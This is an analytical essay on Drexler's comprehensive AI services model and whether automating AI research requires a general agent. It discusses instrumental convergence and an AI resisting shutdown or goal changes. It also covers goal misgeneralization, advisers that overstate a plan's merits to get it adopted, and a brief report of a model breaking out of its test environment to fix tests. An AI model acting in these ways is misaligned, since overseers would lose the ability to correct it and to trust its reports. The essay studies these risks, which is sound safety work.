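# Whether automating research through bounded AI services avoids a general agentic core

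## The question and the terms it needs

Comprehensive AI services (CAIS) is a model of how a growing collection of AI systems, each with a bounded job, might come to do every task people want done without anyone building a single machine that does them all. Eric Drexler (2019) proposed it in *Reframing Superintelligence*, a report from Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. The tasks include building new AI systems, and AI research is the crucial case because a collection that can do it can extend itself. The model matters for safety because many of the most serious worries about AI concern a single general machine with goals of its own. Those worries shrink if research can run without such a machine, but not if the central service called a planner or coordinator is itself such a machine.

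### One research project, done two ways

A researcher might want to know whether removing duplicate documents from a language model's training data makes the model better at arithmetic. This small project has six steps: choose the question, design an experiment, write the code, run it, judge the result, and decide what to do next.

A single agent could do all six steps, carrying what it learned at each step into the next, or six services could do one each. A question service reads recent papers and returns a question, a design service turns the question into an experiment, a coding service turns the experiment into a program, and a running service runs the program and returns the results. A judging service compares the results with the prediction, and a next-step service uses that judgment to choose the next job. Each service stops once it has returned its output.

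The two arrangements usually give much the same answer. But if the small model scores 100 per cent, the most likely explanation is that the test problems leaked into the training data, because small models rarely score that high. Nobody told either system to look for leaks. A capable single agent treats the score as suspicious, searches the data, finds the test problems there and starts again with a fresh test. The ability to do this is in that one agent, along with all its other abilities.

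The running service has done its job once it returns a number, even one that is too good. If the judging service can only compare results, it will report that number as confirmation. A service or a person has to notice that the number is too good, guess at a cause that nobody listed, and order a job that isn't among the existing options. If the judging and next-step services can do this, they have acquired a good part of the single agent's ability, and the other four of the six services have become their tools. If a person does it, the services stay narrow but the research is only partly automatic. The collection might also build a leak detector, since it includes a service for building new services, but a service or a person would still have to recognise the need and describe the detector.

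*General problem-solving* here means the ability to handle surprises for which nobody wrote a rule, by working out how to do tasks that nobody specified or trained for in advance. Many surprises don't require this ability. When a computer crashes halfway through a run, for example, a fixed rule can restart the job.

A *service*, as defined on Alignment Forum's *AI Services (CAIS)* page, is an AI system that delivers a bounded result for some task, using bounded resources and time. An *agent* chooses actions over many steps to bring about an outcome. The *coordinator* is the component that splits a task, assigns the parts to services, and checks and combines the results; in the example, the judging and next-step services share that work. A *general agentic core* would be a single learned component that has general problem-solving ability, pursues goals over many steps, and supports everything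 else in the system. Drexler (2019), in *The Comprehensive AI Services framework*, a set of workshop slides, wrote that the C in CAIS plays the role of the G in AGI (artificial general intelligence). The collection of services is certainly capable of general problem-solving, and the question is whether any single component is too.

### The older picture

The idea of the machine that Drexler wanted to do without is some sixty years old. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, Good (1966) held that human survival depends on building such a machine early. In the passage that Drexler quotes, Good defined it as a machine that far surpasses the cleverest person at every intellectual activity. Since designing machines is one of those activities, it could design better machines, and an "intelligence explosion" would follow. The argument assumes one machine that is good at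 everything, but that machine designs other machines and does not need to rewrite itself. The self-rewriting agent is an extra assumption, which Drexler calls widespread and questionable.

In *The Superintelligent Will*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2012) defended two theses about the goals such a machine might have. According to the orthogonality thesis, more or less any level of intelligence can go with more or less any final goal, so a highly intelligent machine could aim only to calculate digits of pi. According to the instrumental convergence thesis, agents with very different final goals will pursue many of the same intermediate goals, because these help achieve almost any final goal. Survival is the clearest example, since an agent with a goal that "extends some way into the future" can usually do more to achieve it by continuing to exist. The agent therefore has a reason to survive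 even if it places no value on its own existence. By the same reasoning, it has a reason to stop anyone from changing its goals.

Given that condition about the future, a system with a bounded goal, one that ends with its task, has no reason of this kind to survive past the task. It may still have a reason to survive until the task is finished. By Bostrom's reasoning, a coordinator three weeks into a four-week project would have some reason to avoid being switched off in the fourth.

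### Four claims

Drexler's argument that research can be automated task by task contains four claims, and readers can easily accept one and assume that the others follow.

1. AI can improve AI without any system modifying itself.
2. No single component needs general problem-solving.
3. No component needs goals that outlast its task.
4. Unified agents offer no value that services lack.

The safest claim is that a system can improve AI without modifying itself. A program that finds a better design for neural networks does this, and Drexler could point to such programs from 2017. But the claim would still hold if one general agent did all the designing, so it cannot settle whether the system has a general agentic core.

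The answer to the title question depends on the claims about general problem-solving and lasting goals, and either claim can be false while the other is true. A scheduler that tries to keep a computing cluster busy forever, and competes for more machines to do so, has a lasting goal but only a narrow ability. A planner that can handle any research project is general, but its goals are short-lived if it keeps no aim after delivering the plan. The scheduler could be a nuisance and the planner could be misused, but Good's and Bostrom's worries apply in full only to a component that combines the planner's range with the scheduler's persistence.

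Both of these claims concern what research *needs*. Even if both are true, a company may still build the unified agent if it is faster, cheaper, or better with leaked test problems, and research by separate services would then be temporary. So whether the answer lasts depends on the claim about value. Drexler's wording of that claim is a little weaker than the version in the list. He denies that general agents offer "unique and substantial value", which leaves room for small advantages. He also expects scientific curiosity and old ambitions to encourage people to build them anyway.

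### Why a learned core is hard to trust

To build a modern AI system, engineers choose a score, and a training procedure, rather than a programmer, adjusts the numbers in a neural network until the score is high. The numbers are very hard to interpret, and Drexler himself thinks it unwise to count on that changing. Engineers can therefore tell from a high score that a system did well in training, but not which goal, if any, it now pursues.

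*Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) divides the difficulty in two. Outer alignment means choosing a training objective that matches what the programmers want. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes a failure of outer alignment in which feedback on answers made AI systems better at convincing human evaluators but no more often correct. Inner alignment means getting the trained system's own objective to match the training objective. *Inner misalignment* occurs when a trained system pursues a goal other than the one its training rewarded.

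*Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) gives the standard example, a network trained on CoinRun, a video game in which the player starts at the left of a level, dodges enemies and obstacles, and collects a coin. The coin was the only source of reward, and in every training level it lay at the right-hand end. When the researchers moved it to random places, the network dodged as competently as before but generally ignored the coin and carried on to the end of the level. The reward was correct, but the network's skill carried over to the changed levels without the intended goal.

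The problem was easy to fix in this case. Placing coins randomly in just 2 per cent of training levels greatly reduced it. In the replication in *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), scattering coins over the last fifth of each level was enough to produce a player that collected coins anywhere. But the fix was easy because the researchers knew which coincidence to break, and nobody has a list of the coincidences in the training of a system that does research.

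Langosco and colleagues define the failure by behaviour. The system earns low reward, yet its actions are on average more probable if one models it as pursuing some goal than if one models it as a mechanism that pursues nothing. Hubinger and colleagues had a stricter condition in mind, that the network internally searches through possible actions and ranks them by an objective. The CoinRun example does not establish that the agent does this, but its behaviour is bad enough for most practical purposes.

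Generality makes internal search more likely, or so Hubinger and colleagues argue with a small model. Let training have a total amount *P* of selection work to spend on a system that will face *N* situations, each calling for a different policy. The trained system can also do an amount *x* of searching for itself, at the moment of acting, but producing a system able to do so uses up *f(x)* of the training effort. Each situation then receives

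(*P* − *f(x)*) / *N* + *x*.

Training effort is divided among all the situations, whereas the system's own search goes entirely to the one in front of it. As an invented example, suppose *P* is 1,000, each unit of search uses up 10 of it, and a system can manage at most 50 units of search. With 5 situations, a system that does no searching gets 200 units of help in each, and a system that searches to the limit gets 150. With 100 situations the figures are 10 and 55, so greater variety favours the system that searches.

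Hubinger and colleagues call this a toy model with questionable assumptions, and it does not measure any real network. They use it to suggest restricting the tasks on which people train AI systems, perhaps by building many separate services as Drexler proposed. But if the protection comes from restricting tasks, it is weakest where the work is most varied, which in the six-service project means the judging and next-step services.

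Those are also the components whose errors persist. *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026), a survey of failures in agents built on language models, warns that over a long run, even a small difference between the intended and learned objectives can affect many later actions before anyone detects it. Checking individual steps helps find errors in them, but according to the survey, the evidence for such checking comes mainly from mathematics and does not show that it catches an agent pursuing the wrong objective throughout. Developers also cannot yet confidently predict an agent's goal from its training. *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* (2026) studies this problem by testing agents from more than 100 training pipelines in over 250 unfamiliar environments each, and notes that researchers know little about the effect of training in several successive stages.

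### General without being an agent, and the reverse

The CoinRun player is an agent because it acts over many steps towards a goal, but it is not general, since it can only play CoinRun. Some definitions of an agent require even less. *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed* (2025) lists many definitions, including Russell and Norvig's textbook one, which covers anything that perceives its environment and acts on it, and so would include a thermostat. By contrast, a model that can answer a question on any subject, and stops when it has answered, is very general but pursues nothing from one question to the next.

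Current usage blurs the distinction between agency and generality. *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (2026) adopts a definition by Kasirzadeh and Gabriel on which agents act towards goals "across multiple domains", which makes some generality part of being an agent. But it also treats autonomy, efficacy, generality and goal complexity as separate components, and its experiments vary autonomy while holding the other three fixed. *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (2025) likewise treats goal complexity as a matter of degree that depends partly on how many steps a goal takes. A system can rate high on one of these components and low on another.

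Drexler's model also allows for agents. The Alignment Forum page counts agents as services if they learn by trial and error and act in separate episodes that each come to an end. Finding an agent among the services is therefore not an objection to his model unless the agent's goals persist after its task ends.

### Two tests for a core

This report uses two rough tests of its own to look for a core in a working system. Neither test comes from Drexler or his critics.

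- If a weaker component takes the place of this one, does performance fall on every kind of task?
- Does this component decide what the others do?

A component that passes both tests is a good candidate for a core, but neither test is enough on its own. Slower computers would worsen results on every kind of task, but computers are not a core. A ten-line script that calls the six services in a fixed order controls what all of them do, but it would call them in the same order even after a score of 100 per cent. A coding service fails both tests, because a weaker one would harm projects that need difficult code but not a literature review, and it writes what the design service specifies.

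The tests should treat a trained model as one component and replace it everywhere it appears, even if the diagram shows it as several roles. Suppose one model fills all six roles under six sets of instructions. If a weaker model replaced it only in the coding role, the damage would be limited and the system would look like a set of specialists, but replacing it in all six roles would damage everything.

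The two tests also don't show whether a component has a lasting goal. A component could be needed for every task and direct all the other components, yet retain nothing once the project ends. Determining whether it has a lasting goal requires examining what it keeps between tasks and what it does when its work is finished or someone tries to stop it.

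## Drexler's argument that research can be automated task by task

Drexler's 2019 report starts from the premise that advances in AI will let people gradually automate and speed up every human task. The parts of AI research that nobody has automated yet are human tasks, so the report concludes that these advances will let people automate and speed up every part of AI research.

The argument is valid, and its conclusion depends almost entirely on its first premise. Drexler treats that premise as a hypothesis that anyone who expects advanced AI should accept. In a 2018 talk, he recalled a senior person at DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, telling him that one laborious part of building neural networks would require human judgment. Drexler asked whether this person took AI seriously. A DeepMind paper later described a program that chose the settings for training runs better than people did.

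Even so, the conclusion leaves open what kind of system does the work. It would still be true if one general agent learned to do all six steps of the project on duplicate documents, because every task in the project would then be automated. Drexler needs the stronger claim that a bounded system can do each task and that none of these systems has to be general, but the three steps of his argument don't establish it.

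The argument also depends on what counts as a task. For example, a researcher might notice that a score of 100 per cent is suspiciously high and work out why. If this is a task, the premise covers it, but automating it means building a system with general problem-solving ability. If it happens between tasks, the argument doesn't show that it can be automated, and a person still has to do it.

Drexler has a separate reason to expect bounded systems. He argues that research already consists of loosely connected technical jobs, none of which requires universal competence. A chip designer, for example, does not need to know how to construct a benchmark (a standard set of test problems) or invent a training algorithm. For biomedical research, he adds project management and the allocation of money to the list and treats them as jobs like the others. His argument is plausible for jobs that somebody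 has already defined, but it is less obvious that deciding how to divide research into jobs is itself a bounded job.

The 2017 programs that searched for better network designs chose from a set of building blocks, or search space, that people had defined. Drexler expected that new search spaces, fundamental innovations and the definition of tasks would depend on human insight "for some time to come". He argued that automating the remaining routine work would still speed research up a great deal, because people could try out each new idea faster. But the jobs he reserved for people are the ones that most resemble general problem-solving. By his own premise, machines will eventually take over these jobs too, and the three steps give no reason to think that those machines will be narrow.

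### What keeps a service bounded

The case for narrow machines rests partly on the fact that engineers separate the development of AI systems from their use. A company trains a translation system in one place and runs the finished product in another, without the machinery that built it. The company can use far more data and computing on development than any single translation would justify. Because the released version stays fixed, engineers can also test it thoroughly before anyone relies on it.

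Drexler also doubts, on economic grounds, that self-modification will be the normal way to improve an AI system, even where it is possible. He gives the example of self-driving cars. If *N* cars send their experience to one development centre, the centre gathers experience *N* times as fast as a single car could, and each car's share of the training cost falls to 1/*N*, so a car that learned only from its own driving couldn't compete.

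Research complicates this because a research service often produces another AI system. The separation is then between the builder and the system it builds. If people want a better network designer, they use development services to build one, so no system needs to modify itself. But this separation doesn't limit how much a single builder can do.

Drexler also separates learning from competence. People call a child intelligent for learning quickly and an expert intelligent for solving hard problems. Drexler imagines a drug that stops an expert from forming long-term memories but leaves the expert brilliant at the work. The two abilities normally go together in people, but machine learning engineers routinely separate them. A training procedure uses rewards to shape a network, and the finished network then performs without further reward or learning. A highly competent system can therefore be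 fixed, starting each job from the same state.

A fixed system without memory carries nothing from one job to the next, which bears directly on whether a component has lasting goals. But research builds on earlier results, so the next-step service will need a record of past failures, which it will read afresh for each job. The record changes even though the service stays fixed, so a plan in the record could persist through hundreds of separate jobs. That is still better than a plan inside a network, provided that people can read the record and that it contains everything the service passes on to later runs.

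Drexler's most distinctive claim is that strong optimisation makes a system narrower. Other writers on AI risk often treat optimisation as the source of danger, since a system that pursues a goal harder may find more extreme ways to reach it. Drexler compares it to engineers optimising a car for racing, who end up with one that cannot carry a busload of passengers. Abilities unrelated to a system's task require more computation or a larger network, so an optimiser that penalises this extra use of resources will remove them. Drexler concludes that the components of an AI development system would have no spare capacity for plans unrelated to their tasks, such as world domination.

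Drexler says the claim holds only if the objective has limits in space, time and scope, and the scoring penalizes resource use and side effects. Developers who want a narrower system can set the penalty for computing above its market price.

This pressure stops helping when one general ability can handle many rare problems, as an invented example shows. Suppose a judging service gains points for good judgments and loses points for computation. Checking for leaked test problems loses it 2 points in every project and prevents a 50-point loss in a project that has a leak. If 1 project in 100 has a leak, the check prevents an average loss of only half a point per project, so optimisation will remove it. Suppose there are 20 kinds of surprise, each as rare and as damaging as a leak. Twenty separate checks would lose the service 40 points per project and prevent an average loss of 10. A general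 ability to investigate odd results that caught all 20 kinds would prevent the same loss, and if it used only 6 points of computation, the same pressure would preserve it.

Optimisation removes whatever is irrelevant to a service's task, which is very little when the service must judge any experiment. The toy model of Hubinger and colleagues leads to the same conclusion by a different argument. The race car analogy suits a service that runs experiments but fits poorly with one that judges them.

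### Broad knowledge for a narrow task

Narrow tasks can require broad knowledge, and Drexler uses translation to show that such knowledge need not be dangerous. A system that translates chemistry textbooks does better if it knows chemistry, and one that translates novels needs some understanding of human motives. The ideal translation system would have superhuman knowledge of almost everything, but its task would still end once it had turned one string of characters into another.

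Drexler could cite Google's multilingual translation system as an early example. Google had trained one network to translate between 12 pairs of languages, using no more parameters (278 million) than its model for a single pair, and the quality was reasonably close to that of the best single-pair models. Sentences with the same meaning produced similar patterns inside the network whatever language they came from, which suggests that it represented meaning in a form partly independent of language. The examples, the scoring and the limits on computing defined the task well enough without a formal definition of translation.

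The translation system is a good counterexample to the idea that knowledge brings ambition. Bostrom's argument about survival applies to goals that extend into the future, and a translation system has no goal beyond the text in front of it, however much knowledge it contains. Drexler called such a system a superintelligent non-agent in the 2018 talk, which seems fair.

The translation example may not fully carry over to research, and Drexler calls it an open question which tasks are like translation. A general planner that keeps no goal after delivering its plan fits the pattern as well as a translator does, so the example supports the claim that no component needs lasting goals, but not the claim that no component needs to be general. A translation is also finished when it is delivered, whereas other services may follow a programme of experiments for months after the planner has stopped.

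### A design system, level by level

Drexler uses engineering design as an example of planning. He grants that an AI design system would model the outside world, form plans and talk to its users, which are the features that alarm people about AI planners. He then divides the work into levels and asks what each has to do. Suppose a customer wants a drone to carry medicines to remote clinics.

- A conversational level turns the customer's words and sketches into a rough description, such as a small aircraft that can carry two kilograms in bad weather.
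- A specification level turns the description into exact requirements for range, wind, noise and price. It also settles the general approach, such as fixed wings or rotors, and goes back to the customer when requirements conflict.
- The core proposes a design, simulates it, scores it against the requirements, and repeats the cycle with new candidates.
- A shared library stores successful designs in a form that later projects can reuse.

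Other services build and upgrade the design system. Designs that pass screening and compare well with rival designs go into use, and experience with them informs the next round of design.

Human engineers organise design in much the same way. A single opaque agent would also have to do all these jobs, and Drexler writes that hiding requirements in a black box "does not make them go away". No component in his scheme has the task of improving itself or of steering the world towards some state. He expects the real division to be finer, because the methods for designing circuits differ from those for aircraft or chemical synthesis. He counts designing systems from many unlike subsystems as another such method. He thus treats the coordinator's skill as one more specialism, and critics of task-by-task research have most reason to question that assumption.

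The core of the design system selects candidates by score alone. If it were searching for training methods and one run scored 100 per cent because the test problems had leaked, the core would select that run. The correction would have to come from the specification level, where a service or a person could see that the test no longer measured arithmetic.

This arrangement is tolerable in engineering, because the customer can usually recognise a good drone and physics provides fairly trustworthy simulations. Drexler can reasonably say that human oversight adds value here, since the purpose of the job is to give people what they want. In research, the main result is often the discovery that the specification was wrong, and no customer knows in advance why, for example, a small model scored 100 per cent. Task division keeps general problem-solving out of the core of the design system, but in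 research that ability would tend to end up one level above that system.

### Finding the right service

Dividing work among services means deciding which service gets each task. With ten services, a person could keep a list. For very large numbers, Drexler suggests giving every task and every service a vector, a list of numbers that marks a position in a space, and sending each task to a service whose vector is nearby. Neural networks already convert images, sentences and molecules into vectors, placing similar items near each other. Engineers would train the task and service vectors together, so that closeness predicted how well a service would do a task.

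The usual measure of closeness is cosine similarity. For vectors **a** and **b** it is

cos(**a**, **b**) = (*a*₁*b*₁ + *a*₂*b*₂ + … + *a*ₙ*b*ₙ) / (|**a**| |**b**|),

where |**a**| is the length of **a**. Vectors that point the same way score 1, and vectors at right angles score 0. In a space with thousands of dimensions, two directions picked at random almost always score close to 0, so a much higher score is a sign of some real relation.

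In a three-dimensional example, a coding service has the vector (1, 0, 0) and a statistics service has (0, 1, 0). A request for a short program that fits a curve to some results has the vector (0.6, 0.8, 0), whose length is 1. Its similarity is 0.6 to the coding service and 0.8 to the statistics service, so it goes to the statistics service. A request to search the training data for copies of the test problems has the vector (0.1, 0.1, 0.99), and its similarity to each service is about 0.1. If the minimum similarity is 0.5, neither service qualifies.

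The search itself takes little computing. Drexler cites an algorithm that returns 100 near neighbours from more than ten million vectors within milliseconds on one processor, which the Chinese retailer Alibaba used to recommend products. For requests that no existing service covers, he proposes turning first to metalearning services, which have learned how to train new systems for unfamiliar tasks. They cover a wide range of tasks, but the first use on each is slow and takes a lot of data and computing. If those fall short, AI research services can search for new network designs, training algorithms and data sets.

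The request to look for leaked problems passes to a service that builds services, and the argument then depends on what that service must be able to do. The request is unlike anything the existing services handle. The service has to work out what would count as success, find or make training examples, choose a design, test the result, and judge whether it is good enough to use.

Drexler answers that the builder, the service that develops other services, will delegate work as any other high-level service does. Some services will develop the services that develop services, a regress he calls "loopy, not infinite". This regress is not a problem if each round of delegation breaks the request into more familiar tasks. For example, searching for leaked problems might consist of comparing passages of text, which an existing service can do, and deciding how close a match counts as a copy, which the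 statistics service could help with. The builder then only has to combine these pieces.

But something has to break a request that nobody foresaw into tasks, and doing that is general problem-solving. If no service can do it, the request just goes round the loop. Drexler nearly agrees, since he equates general intelligence with an open-ended ability to develop new capabilities. He places this ability in a pool of coordinated services and denies that it is a thing or an agent. That description would be right if the ability were spread across the pool, but misleading if one service worked out all the breakdowns and the rest carried them out.

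He also considers the possibility that generality cannot be divided. In that case, he argues, developers could aim for a *learning kernel*, a compact program that, given computing power, data and sample tasks, can produce systems for translation, chemical synthesis, theorem proving and many other tasks. Developers would select kernels for shortness, measured in bits. A short enough kernel would have a general capacity to learn but contain almost no knowledge. It would have no room for facts about geography or people, and so no basis for plans about the world.

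This is an ingenious way to get generality without an agent, and it may well work for tasks that come with good examples. But a service that identified the need for a leak detector and supplied the examples would require the knowledge of the world that the kernel lacks.

Vector matching has a related limit because it operates only on requests that someone has made. After the suspicious run, the queued request is to compare the result with the prediction. That request matches the judging service almost perfectly, so the system detects no gap and does not call on a backstop.

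### Why a unified agent should be harder to build

Drexler also argues that a unified agent requires whatever general ability requires. This argument doesn't depend on showing that services can do everything unaided. If services need a mechanism for combining chemistry with mathematics, so does the agent. Putting all these abilities in one agent leaves them just as complex and adds demands, because they must fit inside a single autonomous system that modifies itself and pursues its own goals. He thinks people find the agent simpler because they picture a single unit and forget the abilities it must contain.

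Drexler makes a similar case against training one system on everything at once. End-to-end training, in which engineers train all parts of a system together on the final result, had produced startling successes in games and robot movement. Drexler accepts it for building individual services, but argues that a system meant to drive cars, hold conversations and do AI research would need a single set of inputs, outputs and objectives that trained all three well. Researchers in 2017 were struggling to transfer skills even between similar games. Training parts separately also lets a system learn from situations it rarely meets in its main task. Children chasing balls are rare on roads and common in playgrounds, so a car may drive better with a model of children's behaviour trained on data from other places. In the talk, Drexler asked what reward could train one system in organic chemistry, ancient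 Greek and the control of tennis-playing robots, and why anyone would call that one task.

The development of large language models has since partly answered his question. Training a model on the single objective of predicting text teaches it both chemistry and Greek, without anyone specifying either. This considerably weakens the argument about general ability, and Drexler revised his position in 2023 with such models in mind. The problem is treating the number of functions a finished system must perform as a measure of how hard it is to build, since a training procedure can produce many functions that no engineer designed.

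The argument about agency is stronger. A model can be general without having lasting goals, so a persistent, self-modifying agent does require something extra, though how much is uncertain. If the addition is small, the agent's greater complexity would do little to prevent people from building one.

### Concessions about agents

Drexler writes that there is "no bright line" between safe services and unsafe general agents, and he regards such agents as a possible branch off the path of automated research. In the 2018 discussion, he counted many services, including self-driving cars, as agents. Such a service is kept safe by the bound on its goal, which a developer can loosen gradually. If a coordinator's task grows from one experiment to a project and then to a standing programme of research, there may be no point at which anyone would say it had stopped being a service.

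Danger may also come from the way services interact. Drexler denies that a set of services must act as one agent, but he warns that coupled services could develop unintended agent-like behaviour, and he calls for more study of the conditions under which they would. The six-service project couples its services in a loop. The next-step service orders an experiment, the judging service scores it, and the score affects the next order. If the project's funding depended on its scores, and its developers kept the versions of the services that brought in more money, the loop could come to favour larger budgets and experiments that make the project look good, although no service had either as its task. Drexler thinks developers will learn to recognise and avoid arrangements that misbehave, and that this is inherently easier with stable parts than controlling an agent that rewrites itself. Both expectations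 are reasonable for faults that become apparent early.

People could also build the dangerous kind of agent on purpose. A comprehensive set of services would include building such agents, and would make them easier to build. Drexler considers systems that maximise money a particularly difficult problem. One with free access to the internet might bet that share prices will fall, then crash a power grid to make them fall. Although he expects human leaders to keep strategic decisions for themselves, he thinks someone will probably build general agents unless others actively prevent it.

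Drexler hopes that powerful services will come first and that people can use them for defence. He presents the services model both as a description of how AI was already developing and as a recommendation to continue that way. He would not need to recommend it if research were certain to remain the work of services without anyone's effort.

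## The argument that agents displace services because they are more useful

Drexler's claim that general agents offer little that services lack is partly a forecast of what people will pay for. The fullest case against it, which predates his report, is *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, an essay that the pseudonymous writer Gwern began in 2016 and later extended. Gwern gives two reasons to expect agents to outcompete services. Agents earn more because they act without waiting for a person, and they become more capable because they choose their own computation, data, experiments and tools.

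Gwern was arguing against "tool AI", which Holden Karnofsky, co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, had proposed in 2011. Karnofsky's example was Google Maps, which scores possible routes, displays the best one and leaves the driving to the user. An agent would make the same calculation and then act on the result. A service in Drexler's sense can either display a result or act on it, so an argument against tools does not necessarily apply to services.

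### Taking the person out

The economic half of the argument rests on Amdahl's law, a rule about speeding up computers. If one step takes a share *s* of the total time and nobody can shorten it, improving everything else makes the whole process at most 1/*s* times as fast. Gwern applies this to high-speed share trading. If a human overseer accounts for half the delay in each decision, a better program can make the firm at most twice as fast. A competitor without an overseer has no such limit, and may do well even with a program that is worse in other respects.

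One historical example is "advanced chess", in which people play with the help of programs. At first, grandmasters chose most of the moves and used the program to catch blunders. Later, players who were not even grandmasters left most of the play to the program and chose among its suggestions. By about 2007, according to Gwern, human mistakes increasingly decided games, some as trivial as a mouse slip, and people limited themselves to preparing openings.

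His YouTube example involves no overseer. The company replaced a tool that predicted which video a user would watch next with an agent that took account of the later effects of its recommendations. The agent still had only one narrow job. The work's lead author called the change YouTube's largest single launch improvement in two years.

The argument assumes that the person is slow compared with the machine and adds little, that the buyer wants an outcome rather than advice, and that rare disasters aren't damaging enough to make firms keep an overseer. Gwern grants that regulation and fear of disaster may delay the change. Chess suits his case unusually well because the rules are fixed, losing a game does little harm and everyone can see who won. His case fits research less well, since a person may add a great deal by noticing that the specification is wrong.

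Even where all the assumptions hold, only the human overseer is displaced. The trading firm could replace the overseer with a second narrow program that blocks orders above a limit, and it would still be running on services. But Gwern was right that demand is moving toward agents. *Aren't AIs just tools?*, a page that accompanies Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, says that AI companies are trying to make their systems agentic because it makes business sense and their users want it.

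### The price of a review

How much human review slows research depends on how long the machine works between reviews. Suppose a project has twenty steps, and a researcher spends a quarter of an hour reviewing each one before the next begins. If each step takes the machine half an hour, the project takes 20 × (0.5 + 0.25) = 15 hours, compared with 10 without reviews. Many laboratories would accept that delay. If the machine becomes ten times faster, the project takes 6 hours with reviews and 1 hour without.

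| What the researcher reviews | Hours, at 0.5 machine-hours a step | Hours, at 0.05 machine-hours a step |
|---|---|---|
| Every step | 15 | 6 |
| The plan and the result | 10.5 | 1.5 |
| Nothing | 10 | 1 |

The middle row is roughly what Rohin Shah had in mind. Shah, an AI safety researcher who wrote a long summary of Drexler's report, is sceptical of much of it, but he thought that keeping a person in the process need not slow it much, because the AI adviser does most of the thinking and the person only has to check that the result makes sense, perhaps with help from other services. The figures support him, since half an hour is a small delay. But the researcher no longer sees the twenty steps in between. Unless the order of those steps was fixed beforehand, an agent is carrying out a long task, although it stops when it delivers its result.

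Whether this is worthwhile depends on which errors a person can see at the end. Suppose each step goes wrong 2 per cent of the time. About a third of 20-step projects then contain an error, since 1 − 0.98²⁰ is 0.33. If the final review always finds the error and the whole project starts again, the average project takes about 2.2 hours, far less than the six hours needed when a person reviews every step. Reviewing every step becomes faster only when the error rate passes about 7 per cent a step. Errors that are visible in the result therefore give little reason to review each step. The problem is errors that the result doesn't reveal. Leaked test problems that push a score to 100 per cent attract attention, but a smaller leak that adds three points looks like a modest success.

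Drexler distinguishes three ways for people to be involved in automated research. In participation, they act inside the research process. In guidance, they set its objectives and assess its results. In monitoring, they watch it and step in if something looks dangerous. Only participation makes the research wait for people, and he treats it as optional, so people can stay involved without causing delay. In the example, approving each step is participation, while reading the records as the project runs is monitoring.

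Monitoring avoids delay, but people cannot do much of it at these speeds. A researcher who needs fifteen minutes to read each step is still on the fourth when the faster machine finishes the twentieth. Other AI systems then do the careful reading, as Drexler expects, and at least one of them would have to be general enough to notice a problem that nobody foresaw.

Drexler also argues that it is safer to remove people from the fast inner process than from other stages, because basic AI research produces algorithms and training methods, which need not affect the outside world until someone builds an application with them. This is a sound reason to treat a training experiment differently from a missile if the research system stays inside the experiment. *Aren't AIs just tools?* describes how OpenAI's o1 model broke out of its test environment to fix broken tests.

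### Strategy and the dispensable executive

Richard Ngo, an AI researcher who discussed the model with Drexler several times, applied the economic argument to chief executives. He argued that a company has no reason to keep an executive who cannot improve on the strategy one AI recommends or on the way another carries it out. Ngo expected narrow systems to consolidate into one overall system that makes decisions and acts on them, possibly with an unbounded goal such as maximising shareholder value. Drexler agreed that this would be dangerous and thought it more relevant than other threat models.

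A company could remove its executive without merging its services into one agent. A strategy service that reports every quarter could fill the role. Ngo has further reasons to expect a merger, chiefly that many services would need the same mental faculties and that complex work is hard to split. Removing the executive would not by itself create an unbounded goal either. Shareholders could ask for a five-year plan within a budget, though the pressure that removed the executive would also push them to renew the plan without much thought.

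Drexler answers that competition forces people to hand over what he calls tactical decisions, but not strategic ones. Speed can settle the outcome of tactical decisions, such as steering a vehicle, launching a defensive missile or trading shares, and he expects AI to take control of them. Strategic decisions have larger stakes and less urgency. A system that could make an excellent decision could instead offer a person several excellent options, and in an emergency the person could choose among them by instinct. He points out that the United States has planned and revised its nuclear strategy over decades, although the strategy provides for a very swift response. He therefore expects senior decision makers to keep their authority unless someone forces them out.

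Ngo doubted that such authority would amount to much, because a person who stands ready to stop an AI doing a chief executive's work has become something like a board of directors. Shah replied that people have considerable control over today's chief executives, at least compared with what they would have over a superintelligent system pursuing a long-term goal. He compared his own position to using Google Maps, whose directions he nearly always follows, though he checks that they don't send him down a closed road. Gwern uses drivers who follow satellite directions as an example of people losing the skill to check. Both descriptions can be true of the same driver, who can see that a road is closed without knowing the city. A board reading a research strategy has no equally easy way to spot a problem.

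The person's choice must also be real. Drexler notes that an adviser optimised to produce results will learn to get its advice accepted. Suppose plan A would bring 10 units of benefit and the client has a 50 per cent chance of adopting it, while plan B would bring 6 and has a 95 per cent chance. An adviser scored on the actual outcome will recommend B, because its expected benefit is 5.7 units against 5 for A, though the adviser can score even higher by overstating the merits of A. If developers instead score the adviser on what would happen *if* the client adopted the plan, it will recommend A and gain nothing by persuading the client. Drexler concedes that the market may not choose this approach, because the most popular advisers may be the most seductive.

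His distinction is convincing for governments and large companies but harder to apply in a laboratory. Choosing next year's research programme is plainly strategic. Decisions about strange results come up many times a day, as tactical decisions do, yet one of them can overturn the programme. If machines make the frequent decisions and people make the major ones, people will choose among options that the machines' earlier decisions have already shaped.

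### Agents over computation and agents over the world

Gwern gives more weight to his second argument, that acting makes a system more intelligent. His short proof is that an agent that only communicates is a tool, so the best agent can always match the best tool, and can do better wherever actions help. This requires that the agent have enough data to learn when not to act and look far enough ahead for exploration to be worthwhile. The proof compares the best possible systems of each kind, but a laboratory with a limited budget may not get the best possible agent.

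The more persuasive part of the argument lists ways a system can do better by making choices. Within a single calculation, a network can focus on the relevant parts of its input, as modern language models do, or compute for longer when a problem is hard. During training, a system can choose which examples to learn from and how much to change after each one. It can also request new data, search for a better network design, or run experiments and use the result of each to choose the next.

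Choosing each experiment based on earlier results can greatly reduce the number needed. Suppose a model's arithmetic gets worse once duplicates exceed some share of its training data, and a laboratory wants to find that share to within a tenth of a percentage point. Testing every level from 0 to 100 per cent in steps of that size would take about a thousand runs. A system that starts in the middle and halves the remaining range after each result needs ten. Real experiments are noisy and seldom have one clean threshold, but Gwern cites theoretical results on simple problems with the same pattern, in which the number of examples needed grows with log(1/ε) rather than 1/ε, where ε is the tolerated error.

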